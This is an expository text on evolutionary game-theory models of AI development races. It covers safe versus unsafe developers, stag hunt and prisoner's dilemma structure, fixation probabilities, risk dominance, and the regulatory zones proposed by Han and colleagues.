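With the early-race payoffs (A = 1, E = 0, D = 2q and M = q), this becomes t > q/(1 − q). The trust a company needs to be willing to be safe therefore equals the tipping share. With a speed of 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.90, a company needs to be only 18% confident that its rival will be safe. With a setback probability of 0.70, it needs to be 82% confident. When the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the required trust is above 100%, so a company wouldn't choose to be safe even if it were certain that its rival would.

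Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem broadly enough to include both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Their definition requires that both companies be better off if both cooperate, but that each find it rational to defect given what it expects the other to do. An older definition by the philosopher Jon Elster required defection to be the better choice regardless of what others do, which would exclude the stag hunt. But Askell and colleagues also say that a race to the bottom on safety has "a single equilibrium", which fits only the prisoner's dilemma.

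The difference affects which remedies can work. Askell and colleagues list five things that encourage cooperation:

- more trust that the rival will cooperate;
- a higher payoff from mutual cooperation (A);
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher E);
- a smaller gain from defecting alone (a lower D);
- a worse outcome if both defect (a lower M).

In the stag hunt, all five help, because the last four reduce the trust a company needs. In the prisoner's dilemma, universal safety cannot be an equilibrium unless A exceeds D, and neither more trust nor a worse outcome when both companies are unsafe makes that happen. Askell and colleagues point out in a footnote that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

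Askell and colleagues also suggest that a single-round game makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, because real companies interact many times and can retaliate. Repetition turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in Skyrms's example, but not in the early race, where the first round's lead decides who wins the prize. Retaliation would deter unsafe behaviour more if the same companies competed for one prize after another. Askell and colleagues say that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, or that progress might be so rapid that the race is closer to a single round.

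### How the race differs from a stag hunt

The race with q below 1/2 has the payoff order of a stag hunt, but is harsher than the one Skyrms describes. In Skyrms's main example, a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever anyone else does. Skyrms also allows a variation in which hare hunters do slightly better when others hunt stag, because they face less competition for hares. This effect is large in the race, where an unsafe developer gets twice the payoff against a safe rival as against an unsafe one. If the unsafe payoff were q against every rival, the tipping share would be q. With a speed of 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.70, safety would then spread once more than 45% of developers were safe, instead of 82%.

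Players also need cooperation for different reasons in the two games. A stag hunter needs a partner's help to bring down the deer, whereas a safe developer can complete the technology alone and needs only that its rival not overtake it. With no rival, the safe developer would collect the whole prize and earn 2 instead of 1.

One of the more hopeful results about stag hunts is difficult to apply here, because companies cannot choose whom they race against. In work with Robin Pemantle, Skyrms let individuals learn whom to interact with, so that they returned more often to partners with whom they had done well. Stag hunters found one another and prospered, and when individuals changed partners quickly and strategies slowly, the hare hunters came to imitate them. LaCroix and Mohseni rely on a similar effect when they suggest that voluntary agreements could help cooperation spread by letting people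 who are willing to follow a norm join one another. But a company that stays out of such an agreement can still win the prize, unless customers or regulators exclude it from the market.

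## How imitation selects one outcome over another

When universal safety and universal unsafe development are both equilibria, the replicator equation leaves a population at whichever it reaches first. Neither can be called "selected" unless something can move the population between them. Han and colleagues use chance to do this. In their finite population, developers sometimes copy a less successful rival and occasionally try a strategy that nobody else is using. Given enough time, the population moves back and forth between states in which everyone uses the same strategy, and the selected outcome is the one where it spends most of its time.

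### The copying rule

The population has Z developers, usually 100. Suppose k of them are safe and the rest unsafe. Each developer's payoff is its average over races against all the others. A developer doesn't race against itself, so a safe developer has k − 1 safe rivals and an unsafe one has k:

P_S(k) = [(k − 1)Π(S,S) + (Z − k)Π(S,U)] / (Z − 1)

P_U(k) = [kΠ(U,S) + (Z − k − 1)Π(U,U)] / (Z − 1)

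Here Π(S,U) is the payoff for the whole race to a safe developer with an unsafe rival, and likewise for the others. At each step, one developer A compares itself with another developer B and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(P_B − P_A)))

This is the Fermi rule, and β is the intensity of selection. If β is 0, the probability of copying is always one half, so payoffs have no influence. If β is very large, developers copy anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less. With β = 0.1, the value in most of Han and colleagues' calculations, a developer has a 73% chance of copying a rival who earns 10 more and a 27% chance of copying one who earns 10 less.

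β multiplies the difference in payoffs, so its value means little without knowing the payoff units. In an early race, making the prize ten times larger has the same effect as making β ten times larger.

### From one newcomer to the whole population

Han and colleagues assume that random changes of strategy (mutations) are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. At most two strategies are then present at once, so the only kind of number needed is the fixation probability, which is the probability that a new strategy, starting with one player, takes over a population in which everyone else uses the same other strategy.

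To calculate it, follow the number of safe developers, k, which changes by at most one per step. It rises if an unsafe developer copies a safe one and falls if a safe developer copies an unsafe one. The two kinds of meeting are equally frequent, so only the copying probabilities matter. Under the Fermi rule, a fall is more likely than a rise by the factor

r(k) = e^(−β[P_S(k) − P_U(k)])

A lone safe developer in an unsafe population then takes over with probability

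ρ_S = 1 / [1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)r(2)…r(Z − 1)]

If payoffs have no influence, every factor is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/Z, or 1% among 100 developers. The same method gives ρ_U, the probability that a lone unsafe developer takes over a safe population.

The population now jumps between uniform states, and the stationary distribution is the long-run share of time it spends in each. With only safe and unsafe strategies, the population is all safe for a share ρ_S/(ρ_S + ρ_U) of the time. Adding the conditionally safe strategy doubles the odds of finding the population safe in an early race, because this strategy earns the same as unconditional safety and is equally likely to take over an unsafe population. If ρ_S and ρ_U were equal, the population would then be safe two thirds of the time, only because the model lists two safe strategies and one unsafe one. The worked figures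 below use two strategies.

### Risk dominance

Dividing one fixation probability by the other cancels nearly everything:

ρ_S/ρ_U = e^(β × the sum of P_S(k) − P_U(k) from k = 1 to k = Z − 1)

The more successful strategy in the long run is therefore the one that earns more when the payoff gap is added up over every possible mixture. The gap changes by the same amount with each additional safe developer, so in a large population its average over all mixtures is almost exactly its value at an even split. Safety wins if

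Π(S,S) + Π(S,U) > Π(U,S) + Π(U,U)

A strategy that meets this condition is risk dominant, a term from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Weidenholzer (2010) explains in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that a risk-dominant strategy is the best response to a player who is equally likely to choose either strategy.

In the simplified early race, the condition becomes 1 + 0 > 2q + q, so safety is risk dominant only when q < 1/3. Han and colleagues write it as p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), so with a speed of 1.5, the setback probability must exceed 0.78. The tipping share, q/(1 − q), gives the same result, since it falls below one half when q falls below 1/3.

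For q between 1/3 and 1/2, universal safety is an equilibrium and gives everyone a higher payoff, yet the population spends most of its time unsafe. Two of the four payoffs in the condition arise only when a safe developer meets an unsafe one. Such meetings are rare in a uniform population, but their payoffs determine whether the safe or the unsafe population lasts.

### A race where safety is stable but doesn't last

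Take a speed of 1.5, a setback probability of 0.7, a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds, 100 developers and β = 0.1. Then q is 0.45. Leaving out the small revenue terms, two safe developers earn 50 each per round and two unsafe ones 22.5 each. In a mixed pair, the unsafe developer earns 45 and the safe one nothing. With k safe developers, the payoff gap is

P_S(k) − P_U(k) = (27.5k − 2277.5)/99

It is negative up to k = 82 and positive from k = 83.

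Suppose everyone is unsafe and one developer becomes safe. It earns nothing, while the others average 22.7, so it is about 9.7 times as likely to become unsafe again as to be imitated. Even with 50 safe developers, their number is still 2.5 times as likely to fall as to rise. Selection favours unsafe development until 83 developers are safe, so the population can reach that point only by chance. Multiplying these ratios, r(1) to r(82), gives e^94.1, so the barrier out of universal unsafe development is e^−94.1, or about 10⁻⁴¹.

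When all the others are safe, a single unsafe developer also does worse than they do, earning 45 against their 49.5. But it is only 1.6 times as likely to switch to safety as to be copied, and once 18 developers are unsafe, selection favours unsafe behaviour. The barrier to reaching that point is a factor of e^−3.9, or about 1 in 48.

The fixation probabilities are lower than the barriers because a population can wander near the tipping point and then turn back. A lone safe developer takes over with a probability of about 10⁻⁴², and a lone unsafe one with a probability of about 1 in 720, compared with 1 in 100 under random copying. Selection therefore protects the safe population, but far too weakly to balance the barrier that protects the unsafe one. Restoring the revenue terms, with no detection, changes the barriers only to e^−93.2 and e^−4.3.

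The same calculation for other setback probabilities gives:

| p_r | q | Lone safe developer takes over | Lone unsafe developer takes over | Selected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 10⁻⁸⁸ | 65% | All unsafe |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 10⁻⁴² | 0.14% | All unsafe |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻²⁵ | All safe |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.007% | 10⁻⁶² | All safe |

When q is 0.45, a run of chance events can end universal safety but cannot realistically restore it. To restore it, a regulator would have to change the payoffs or get most developers to switch to safe behaviour at once.

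These extreme odds depend on β and Z as well as on the race. The exponents are proportional to β and roughly proportional to Z, the number of developers. At β = 0.001, the lowest value that Han and colleagues tried for the early race, the population in the worked example would still be all safe 29% of the time. The boundary at q = 1/3 does not depend on β.

### How long is the long run?

Suppose one developer a year tries a new strategy. With a setback probability of 0.70, an all-safe population would last about 720 years on average, longer than any technology race. With a setback probability of 0.80, safety is the selected outcome, but an initially unsafe population would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to become safe, far longer than the age of the universe.

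Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, avoid this confusion by separating four time horizons. In the short run, a population stays near its starting point, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run, it reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it started. In their "ultralong run", which is the horizon a stationary distribution describes, random shocks move the population between equilibria often enough that its starting point no longer matters.

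This hardly matters when q exceeds 1/2, because the population has no barrier to cross on its way to unsafe development. At a setback probability of 0.60, unsafe development usually spreads to the whole population from the first or second developer to cut corners. When q is below 1/2 and the population is large and well mixed, the starting point is a better guide to what developers will do over any period that concerns a regulator. If a new field begins with safe habits and q is 0.45, those habits last a long time in the model, even though the race counts as one where unsafe development is selected.

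### The theorems behind risk dominance

This method of choosing between equilibria predates Han and colleagues. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) added a low, constant rate of mutation to a finite population in which the more successful strategy spreads. They found that mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that can persist in the long run. In games with two strategies and two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives, even if the other would give everyone a higher payoff.

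The proof compares how many mutations it takes to leave each equilibrium. Between mutations, players in this model never move toward the less successful strategy, so a population leaves an equilibrium only when enough players mutate to carry it past the tipping point. With the payoffs of the worked race, 83 developers would have to become safe at about the same time to end universal unsafe development, but only 18 would have to cut corners to end universal safety. If each mutation has a small probability ε, the first event has a probability of order ε⁸³ and the second of order ε¹⁸. As ε shrinks, the population therefore spends nearly all its time in universal unsafe development, which is harder to leave.

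Peyton Young independently reached the same conclusion with a different model, which Weidenholzer describes. In Young's model, players come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and respond to a small sample of recent encounters. In games with two strategies, they also settle on the risk-dominant convention in the long run. This agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on any one account of how people learn. However, both models assume that mistakes are equally likely in every state.

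Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed how much the selected outcome depends on the assumption of equal mutation rates. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose strategy 1 and 6 each if both choose strategy 2. If they choose differently, the player of strategy 1 gets 0 and the player of strategy 2 gets 4. Strategy 2 is risk dominant because it earns 5 on average against an evenly split population, while strategy 1 earns 4. If everyone plays strategy 1, about 40% of players must mutate before the population moves to strategy 2, whereas the reverse move requires about 60%. Equal mutation rates therefore select strategy 2.

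But when everyone plays strategy 1, they all get the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to experiment. Suppose the mutation rate is ε while strategy 2 prevails and ε^a while strategy 1 does. In a population of size N, the probability of leaving strategy 1 is then of order ε^(0.4aN), and the probability of leaving strategy 2 is of order ε^(0.6N). If a is greater than 3/2 and the population is large, the prediction reverses and strategy 1 is selected.

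Bergin and Lipman prove a general version of this. Suitable small mutation rates can select any long-run outcome that is possible without mutations, including any strict equilibrium (one where each player's strategy is the only best response). One rate has to vanish faster than the other as both approach zero; a fixed ratio, such as one rate being twice the other, isn't enough. They argue that modellers who have no account of why mutations occur have no grounds for assuming equal rates, though they don't claim that real rates differ in this way.

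Their example favours safety when applied to the race. Developers in an unsafe population earn 22.5 when 50 is available, so they have more reason to experiment than developers who already earn 50. In Han and colleagues' method, every transition begins with a single newcomer, so in the limit of rare mutations, any difference in how fast the two populations' rates of experimentation vanish decides the outcome. At actual rates, however, an unsafe population in the worked race with 100 developers would need to experiment about 10³⁹ times as often as a safe one to spend half of the time safe. The theorem exposes a gap in the argument for risk dominance, but realistic differences in how often developers experiment are too small to change the outcome in a population this large.

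### Copying rules that select something else

The Fermi rule is an assumption. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, players abandon a strategy when its payoff is lower than they hoped for, and then copy somebody at random. Luck affects payoffs, so players sometimes drop the better strategy. One mutation is enough to start an escape from an equilibrium, because mistakes in learning can carry the population the rest of the way. The wait for an escape can be much shorter than in the model of Mailath and colleagues. The long-run outcome is sometimes the equilibrium with the higher payoff, even when the other is risk dominant.

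The outcome depends on the probabilities of abandoning each strategy, which need not rise and fall in step with payoffs. Under the Fermi rule, the logarithm of r(k) is proportional to the payoff gap, so the sum of payoff gaps decides the outcome. If developers instead copied each strategy in proportion to its payoff, the sum would be over logarithms of payoffs, and in a large population safety would need q below about 1/4 rather than 1/3. With a speed of 1.5, the required setback probability would rise from 0.78 to 0.83.

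Players may instead copy whoever did best. According to Weidenholzer, Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo found that this kind of imitation leads to the equilibrium with the higher payoff when players meet at random. Two newcomers who happen to meet can earn more than anyone else, and the rest then copy them. In the race, this would seem to help safety when q is below 1/2, because two safe developers have the highest average payoff of any developers.

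Companies, however, see individual results rather than averages. In the worked race, an unsafe developer who avoids a setback earns at least 75 per round, and a safe one never earns more than 50. A company that copied the best visible result would copy an unsafe developer whenever one had avoided a setback, even at a setback probability of 0.9, when nine out of ten always-unsafe winners lose everything. The developers in Han and colleagues' model compare average payoffs, which include the failures, so the model may understate how quickly unsafe habits spread among companies that study only the survivors.

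### Who races against whom

In the models so far, everyone meets everyone. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) compares this with players who meet only a few neighbours. In a large, uniformly mixing population, history largely determines what people do, but with local interaction the population can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium soon enough for that prediction to matter.

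In Ellison's model, players sit around a circle. Suppose each developer races only against its two neighbours and chooses the best response to what they did last. A developer with one safe and one unsafe neighbour earns on average 0.5 by being safe and 1.5q by being unsafe, in the units of the simplified matrix. If q is above 1/3, a single unsafe developer can lead both neighbours to become unsafe, and the behaviour can then spread from neighbour to neighbour until the whole circle is unsafe. If q is below 1/3, safety can spread from a single safe developer in the same way, provided its neighbours respond before it switches to being unsafe.

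Weidenholzer notes that on the circle, the expected wait for the risk-dominant strategy to spread depends on the number of neighbours and not on the size of the population, so it stays short even in a very large population. Local interaction also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection, because unequal mutation rates matter less as the circle gets larger. A small group is enough to start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy, while reversing it takes a number of mutations that grows with the population.

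*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that a population can also switch sooner if it passes through a series of stable states that lie close together. The race model has no such intermediate states in an early race, because a developer who adds a few precautions still loses to one who adds none.

Networks can change which outcome wins as well as how long it takes to arrive, depending on how developers choose their strategies. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that on any network, the risk-dominant strategy survives in the long run if players choose best responses and all mistakes are equally likely. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, developers imitate one another instead. Regular grids made little difference to the amount of unsafe development. Networks where a few developers have very many rivals and most have few reduced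 it for almost every combination of parameters. The reduction was larger when a developer's rivals also tended to race each other. But companies competing for one global market are closer to the fully mixed case, where every developer competes with every other, than to either kind of network.

### Five firms instead of a hundred

Most technology races have few serious competitors. This makes chance matter more, because fewer developers have to switch to change the outcome. It also favours unsafe development, because a firm that cuts corners takes the prize from the same firms that will compare themselves with it.

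When Z developers race in pairs, imitation selects safety exactly when q < (Z − 2)/(3Z − 2). This threshold is 0.33 for 100 developers and 0.23 for five. At a speed of 1.5, imitation selects safety among five developers only if the probability of a setback is above 0.85.

Han and colleagues find a stricter condition when each race has five competitors drawn from a large population. Safety wins only if q is below 1/(5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)), or about 0.09, so the setback probability must exceed 0.94. If the same five firms make up both the race and the whole population of imitators, no level of risk short of certain ruin is enough for safety to win. Whenever at least one firm is unsafe, the safe firms get no prize, so the unsafe ones always look more successful.

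These are the shares of time that a population would spend all safe in an early race with a speed of 1.5, a prize per round of 100 and β = 0.1:

| Population | p_r = 0.70 | p_r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 developers, racing in pairs | Practically 0% | Practically 100% |
| 5 firms, racing in pairs | 0.08% | 93% |
| 5 firms, all in one race | 0.008% | 4% |

Waiting times are also shorter with fewer firms. When five firms race in pairs with a setback probability of 0.70, a lone safe firm converts the others in about one in 2,000 attempts, compared with one in 10⁴² among 100 developers. A lone unsafe firm converts the others in 63% of attempts. The claim that safety is almost never regained by chance is therefore much weaker for five firms, but safety is also lost more easily. Bergin and Lipman's objection is also stronger here, because an unsafe group would need to experiment only about 1,200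 times as often as a safe one for the two states to last equally long on average.

### Firms that plan ahead

A firm that copies the leader may cut corners when a firm that works out its own best response would stay safe. In a single race between five firms with a setback probability of 0.90, each firm earns 20 per round if all are safe. If one firm alone cuts corners, it earns 15 on average and the others earn nothing. An imitator copies the corner-cutter because 15 is more than 0. A firm that works out its best response compares 15 with the 20 it could earn by staying safe, and it stays safe if it is at least 87% confident that each of its rivals will too.

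At a setback probability of 0.70, planning doesn't help. A lone corner-cutter earns 45 instead of 20, so a firm that understands the payoffs makes the same decision as one that copies. The same is true of races between two developers when q is above 1/2. There the prediction of unsafe development doesn't depend on imitation or mutation, and objections to equilibrium selection don't affect it, provided the payoffs are right and the firms can't make a binding agreement.

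Between two planners, risk dominance matters when q is below 1/2 because it concerns how confident each must be that the other will be safe, rather than what happens in the distant future. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be safe only if q is below 1/3. When q is 0.45, it needs to be 82% confident that its rival will be safe. Firms that know each other may be that confident, but a crowd of strangers would not. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly played a three-player game with one equilibrium that paid more and another that was risk dominant. Fixed groups quickly settled on the equilibrium that paid more, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

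Foresight helps a firm less when it wants to lead an unsafe group back to safety, because the firm would have to give up the prize in every race until all its rivals had followed.

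## When regulation is needed: the three regions of risk and speed

In an early race, developers earn more when all are safe if the risk-adjusted speed q is below 1, but imitation selects safety only if q is below 1/3. A regulator can't observe q directly, but it can try to estimate how much faster developers move when they skip precautions and how often skipping them ends in ruin. Han and colleagues therefore plot the two conditions as boundaries on a graph, with speed on one axis and setback probability on the other. The boundaries separate races where enforcing safety would make developers better off from those where it would change nothing or make them worse off.

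### The map of an early race

Since q = s(1 − p_r), the condition q < 1 is the same as p_r > 1 − 1/s, and q < 1/3 is the same as p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). The map has three zones:

- In the compliance zone, above 1 − 1/(3s), safety pays more and imitation selects it.
- In the dilemma zone, between the two boundaries, safety pays more but imitation selects unsafe development.
- In the innovation zone, below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development pays more and imitation selects it.

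The table also shows the line at 1 − 1/(2s), where the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt:

| Speed of unsafe work | Dilemma zone begins | Stag hunt begins | Dilemma zone ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Han and colleagues calculated the long-run behaviour of 100 developers at a speed of 1.5, with a 50% chance in each round that unsafe work is detected. The population is unsafe nearly 100% of the time at a setback probability of 0.6, inside the dilemma zone, and close to 0% of the time at 0.9, in the compliance zone.

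In the dilemma zone, the loss from unsafe development is negligible at the lower boundary, where q is 1 and safe and unsafe populations earn the same. Just below the upper boundary, an unsafe population earns only about a third of what a safe one would. Safety is also easiest to sustain near the upper boundary. At a speed of 1.5 and a setback probability between 0.67 and 0.78, universal safety is an equilibrium, so a regulator can stop intervening once enough developers are safe. Below 0.67, universal safety is not an equilibrium, and the regulator has to keep changing the payoffs for as long as the race lasts.

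Higher speed raises both boundaries and narrows the dilemma zone between them, which has a width of 2/(3s). A regulator who knows the risk exactly can therefore still make the wrong decision by misjudging speed. Suppose the setback probability is 0.6. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the race is in the dilemma zone and developers would gain from enforced safety. If it is three times as fast, q is 1.2, and enforced safety would reduce their income by a sixth.

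The dilemma zone is widest when cutting corners saves almost no time. If unsafe developers are only 1% faster, it covers risks from 0.01 to 0.67. This is because any lead wins the whole prize in the model, so a 1% advantage doubles a developer's income. The map is least believable for such small advantages, because in a real race luck would often outweigh them and the temptation to cut corners would be much weaker.

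Han and colleagues conclude that regulation to enforce safety is necessary only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone it would have no effect, and in the innovation zone it would reduce income, at least if only developers' payoffs count. They add that encouragement might still help in these two zones while developers are exploring and don't yet imitate one another closely.

The claim about the compliance zone holds only in the very long run. At a speed of 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.8, safe behaviour spreads only if at least about 43% of developers are already safe. If only 30% are safe at the start, they will become unsafe too, and chance won't reverse this within any useful time. Such an industry needs a push towards safety, even though it is in the zone where regulation is thought to be unnecessary.

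### Why conditional safety barely moves the boundary

The threat of retaliation hardly shrinks the dilemma zone, because the lead from the first round decides who wins the prize. With a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds and no detection, unconditional safety is risk dominant over unsafe development when the setback probability is above 0.775, and conditional safety is when it is above 0.769.

Conditional safety is more successful in the shorter race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed for human players, which lasts nine rounds on average. In their evolutionary model of that race, which has four strategies, always being unsafe does best when the risk is low, because players lose little by going faster. Conditional safety does best when the risk is highest.

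### More than two racers

Most races have more than two competitors, and Han and colleagues find that this widens the dilemma zone. The lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, because adding competitors divides the prize among more developers whether all are safe or all are unsafe. The upper boundary rises to

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

and N is the number of racers. The formula comes from adding up the prize that each strategy earns over every possible mix of racers. Safe developers get a share only when all N are safe, and that share is 1/N. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N, which adds up to H_N. Multiplying this sum by q allows for speed and setbacks, so safety wins if 1/N > q·H_N.

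At a speed of 1.5, the results are:

| Racers | A lone corner-cutter loses by it above | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With five teams, the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94 and covers most of the map at this speed.

One unsafe developer is enough to deprive every safe developer of the prize, and larger races are more likely to include one. Suppose 90% of developers are safe. In a race between two, a safe developer has a 90% chance that its rival is also safe. In a race between five, the chance that all four rivals are safe is 66%, and in a race between ten it is 39%. The safe developer's expected prize therefore falls as the race grows, while an unsafe developer still wins outright whenever all its rivals are safe.

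The number of competitors can matter as much as the risk. At a speed of 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.85, imitation favours safe behaviour if developers race in pairs, but not if they race in groups of three or more.

### Late races, where the dilemma reverses

In a late race the prize hardly matters, so developers care about the revenue from each round. With a round benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no detection, each developer in a safe population earns 1 per round, and each developer in an unsafe one earns 2(1 − p_r), where p_r is the setback probability. Unsafe developers therefore earn more whenever p_r is below 0.5. Speed doesn't affect this boundary, because developers of equal speed split the revenue equally however fast they are.

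Conditional safety now makes a large difference. A conditionally safe developer earns 1 against its own kind and about 2 against an unsafe rival, because it soon becomes unsafe too. An unsafe developer earns about 2(1 − p_r) against either. Conditional safety is risk dominant if 1 + 2 > 4(1 − p_r), or when the setback probability p_r is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation selects conditional safety even though everyone would earn more from unsafe development. The early race has the opposite problem, since imitation there can select unsafe development when safety would be better for everyone.

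As races get longer, the dilemma zone narrows and closes, then reopens with the dilemma reversed, so that safe behaviour wins where unsafe behaviour would be better for all. With a prize of 10,000 and a speed of 1.5, the zone's two boundaries cross at about 9,100 rounds and a setback probability of 0.45. Han and colleagues likewise conclude that risk-taking should be promoted in races longer than about 10,000 rounds.

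Han and colleagues give two examples from a race of a million rounds with a setback probability of 0.4. When unsafe work has a 10% chance of being detected in each round, the population is unsafe 13% of the time. Repeating the calculation shows that it is conditionally safe about 70% of the time. When the chance is 90%, unsafe development disappears. From results like these, they conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in the late dilemma zone, and that less monitoring would do this.

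These examples belong to different zones. At 10% detection, a wholly unsafe population would earn 1.19 per round against 1 for a safe one, so safety is selected although it pays less. At 90% detection, an unsafe population would earn only 0.23, because its products are so often found to be unsafe and earn nothing. Safety is then both selected and preferred, but it is preferred only because monitoring has reduced what unsafe work earns. The safe population still earns 1, less than the 1.2 an unsafe population would earn with no monitoring. Han and colleagues note that average payoffs are lower when heavy monitoring removes the dilemma this way.

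The late reversal has two causes. One is the assumption that a conditionally safe developer who copies an unsafe rival runs no risk of a setback, which is doubtful in a late race, where both developers depend on revenue. If the conditionally safe developer bore the same risk as its rival, the boundary for conditional safety would move from 0.25 to 0.5, the point where safety starts to give the higher payoff, and the zone between the two boundaries would vanish. In the example with 10% detection, the population would be unsafe about 70% of the time instead of 13%.

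Han and colleagues tested a variant that supports this. In it, an unsafe developer's setback also wipes out its rival's income, so the conditionally safe developer does bear the risk. The two boundaries then coincide, and the dilemma zone created by conditional safety disappears.

Monitoring is the other cause, and it doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose the setback probability is 0.2 and unsafe work has a 50% chance of being detected. An unsafe population would earn 1.2 per round, while a safe one would earn 1. Yet unconditional safety is risk dominant, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its rival's unsafe work is detected. Without monitoring, imitation would select unsafe development and everyone would earn 1.6. The late race is therefore a better argument against closely monitoring low-risk work than for encouraging risk in general.

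Adding competitors enlarges the late dilemma zone too. Without detection, the zone runs from c/b to Nc/b, where c is the safety cost, b is the benefit per round and N is the number of teams. If b is 6 and c is 1, it covers setback probabilities from 0.17 to 0.33 with two teams and from 0.17 to 0.83 with five. The zone grows because the teams divide a fixed revenue while each pays the full cost of precautions. Five safe teams earn 1.2 each and spend 1 of it on safety. The result reflects a market too small to pay for everyone's precautions and does not show that the precautions are worthless.

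*AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation by members of the same team, calls early races "AI sprints" and late ones "AI marathons". It recommends regulating sprints first, because regulating marathons could stifle them. This oversimplifies the map, because enforcing safety would not benefit a sprint in the innovation zone or harm a marathon with a high setback probability. A regulator also cannot identify a sprint from its expected finishing date without knowing the size of the prize.

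### Developers with many rivals and developers with few

The map assumes that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In reality, some companies compete in many markets and others in only one or two. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, which Theodor Cimpeanu and four co-authors published in *Scientific Reports* in 2022, tests whether this difference changes the map.

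The simulations place developers on a network, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. Each developer is randomly assigned to start as either always safe or always unsafe, and there is no conditional strategy. The simulations compare a fully mixed population of 100 developers, a square grid of 1,024, and scale-free networks of 1,000 with an average of four links per developer. In a scale-free network, most developers have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many.

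In early races, safe behaviour survived at much lower setback probabilities on scale-free networks than on the grid. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear.

Hubs seem to help because their neighbours copy them, which raises a safe hub's payoff and lowers an unsafe hub's. Suppose the speed is 1.5 and the setback probability is 0.5, so that q is 0.75, and a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival. A safe hub with 40 rivals, half of them safe, earns 20. An unsafe neighbour with only two rivals can earn at most 3, so the hub's neighbours copy the hub. Once they are all safe, the hub earns 40. An unsafe hub with the same mix of rivals starts at 45, but its payoff falls to 30 once its neighbours have all copied it. Safe hubs then earn more than unsafe ones when hubs compare payoffs with each other.

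This explanation depends on developers copying whoever has the highest total income. When the simulations divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals, most of the benefit disappeared and the results again resembled those for the fully mixed population. In late races, this change produced more unsafe behaviour than in the mixed population in some parts of the map where safety had the higher payoff. So if companies judge a practice by its return on each project rather than by the size of the firms that use it, the original map is still the better guide.

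The same simulations tested what happens when a few developers always act safely, whatever the payoffs, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In an early race with a setback probability of 0.5, which is in the dilemma zone, making the hubs permanently safe sharply reduced unsafe behaviour among the other developers. Making less connected developers safe as well reduced it further, but the effect soon levelled off. At a setback probability of 0.1, where unsafe development has a higher payoff, the same intervention reduced unsafe behaviour more gradually. The paper concludes that a regulator unsure of the risk could concentrate on a few hubs without suppressing much useful innovation.

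That advice doesn't apply to late races. In most late-race runs, one permanently safe developer (0.1% of the population) in the largest hub was enough to make everyone safe, even where unsafe development would have had a higher payoff. A regulator who targets hubs still needs to know whether the race is early or late.

Targeting also fails without hubs. When 10% of a fully mixed population was permanently safe, the others hardly changed their behaviour. The case for regulating a few influential firms therefore depends on hubs, which a race for one global market would not have. Even on scale-free networks, extra help for permanently safe hubs produced only slight improvements. One test gave them an enormous subsidy, so that others would always copy them, and another gave them extra income as if they could move quickly.

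In late races, scale-free networks encouraged unsafe development where it was more beneficial, which reduced the need to promote risk-taking. But unsafe development sometimes persisted where safety would have been more beneficial.

### Racers who start unequal

On these networks, developers have different numbers of rivals but the same abilities. Some recent models give one competitor a head start. These models do not use imitation, so they have no zones in Han and colleagues' sense, but they show how much those zones depend on assuming that developers are evenly matched and that the fastest takes the whole prize.

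*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can each race or accept a moratorium. If both pause, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about how the technology will develop. Racing alone improves a country's odds of winning by a factor of e^((1 − s)/σ), where s is now the level of safety while racing, set at 0.85, rather than speed.

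If σ is 0.15, racing alone multiplies a country's odds of winning by about 2.7. If the two countries are equal, this raises the racing country's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. A frontrunner whose lead is three times σ gains much less, going from 95% to 98%, and the laggard would go from 5% to 12% if it raced alone instead. In Han and colleagues' race, by contrast, the slightest speed advantage over a safe rival makes winning certain.

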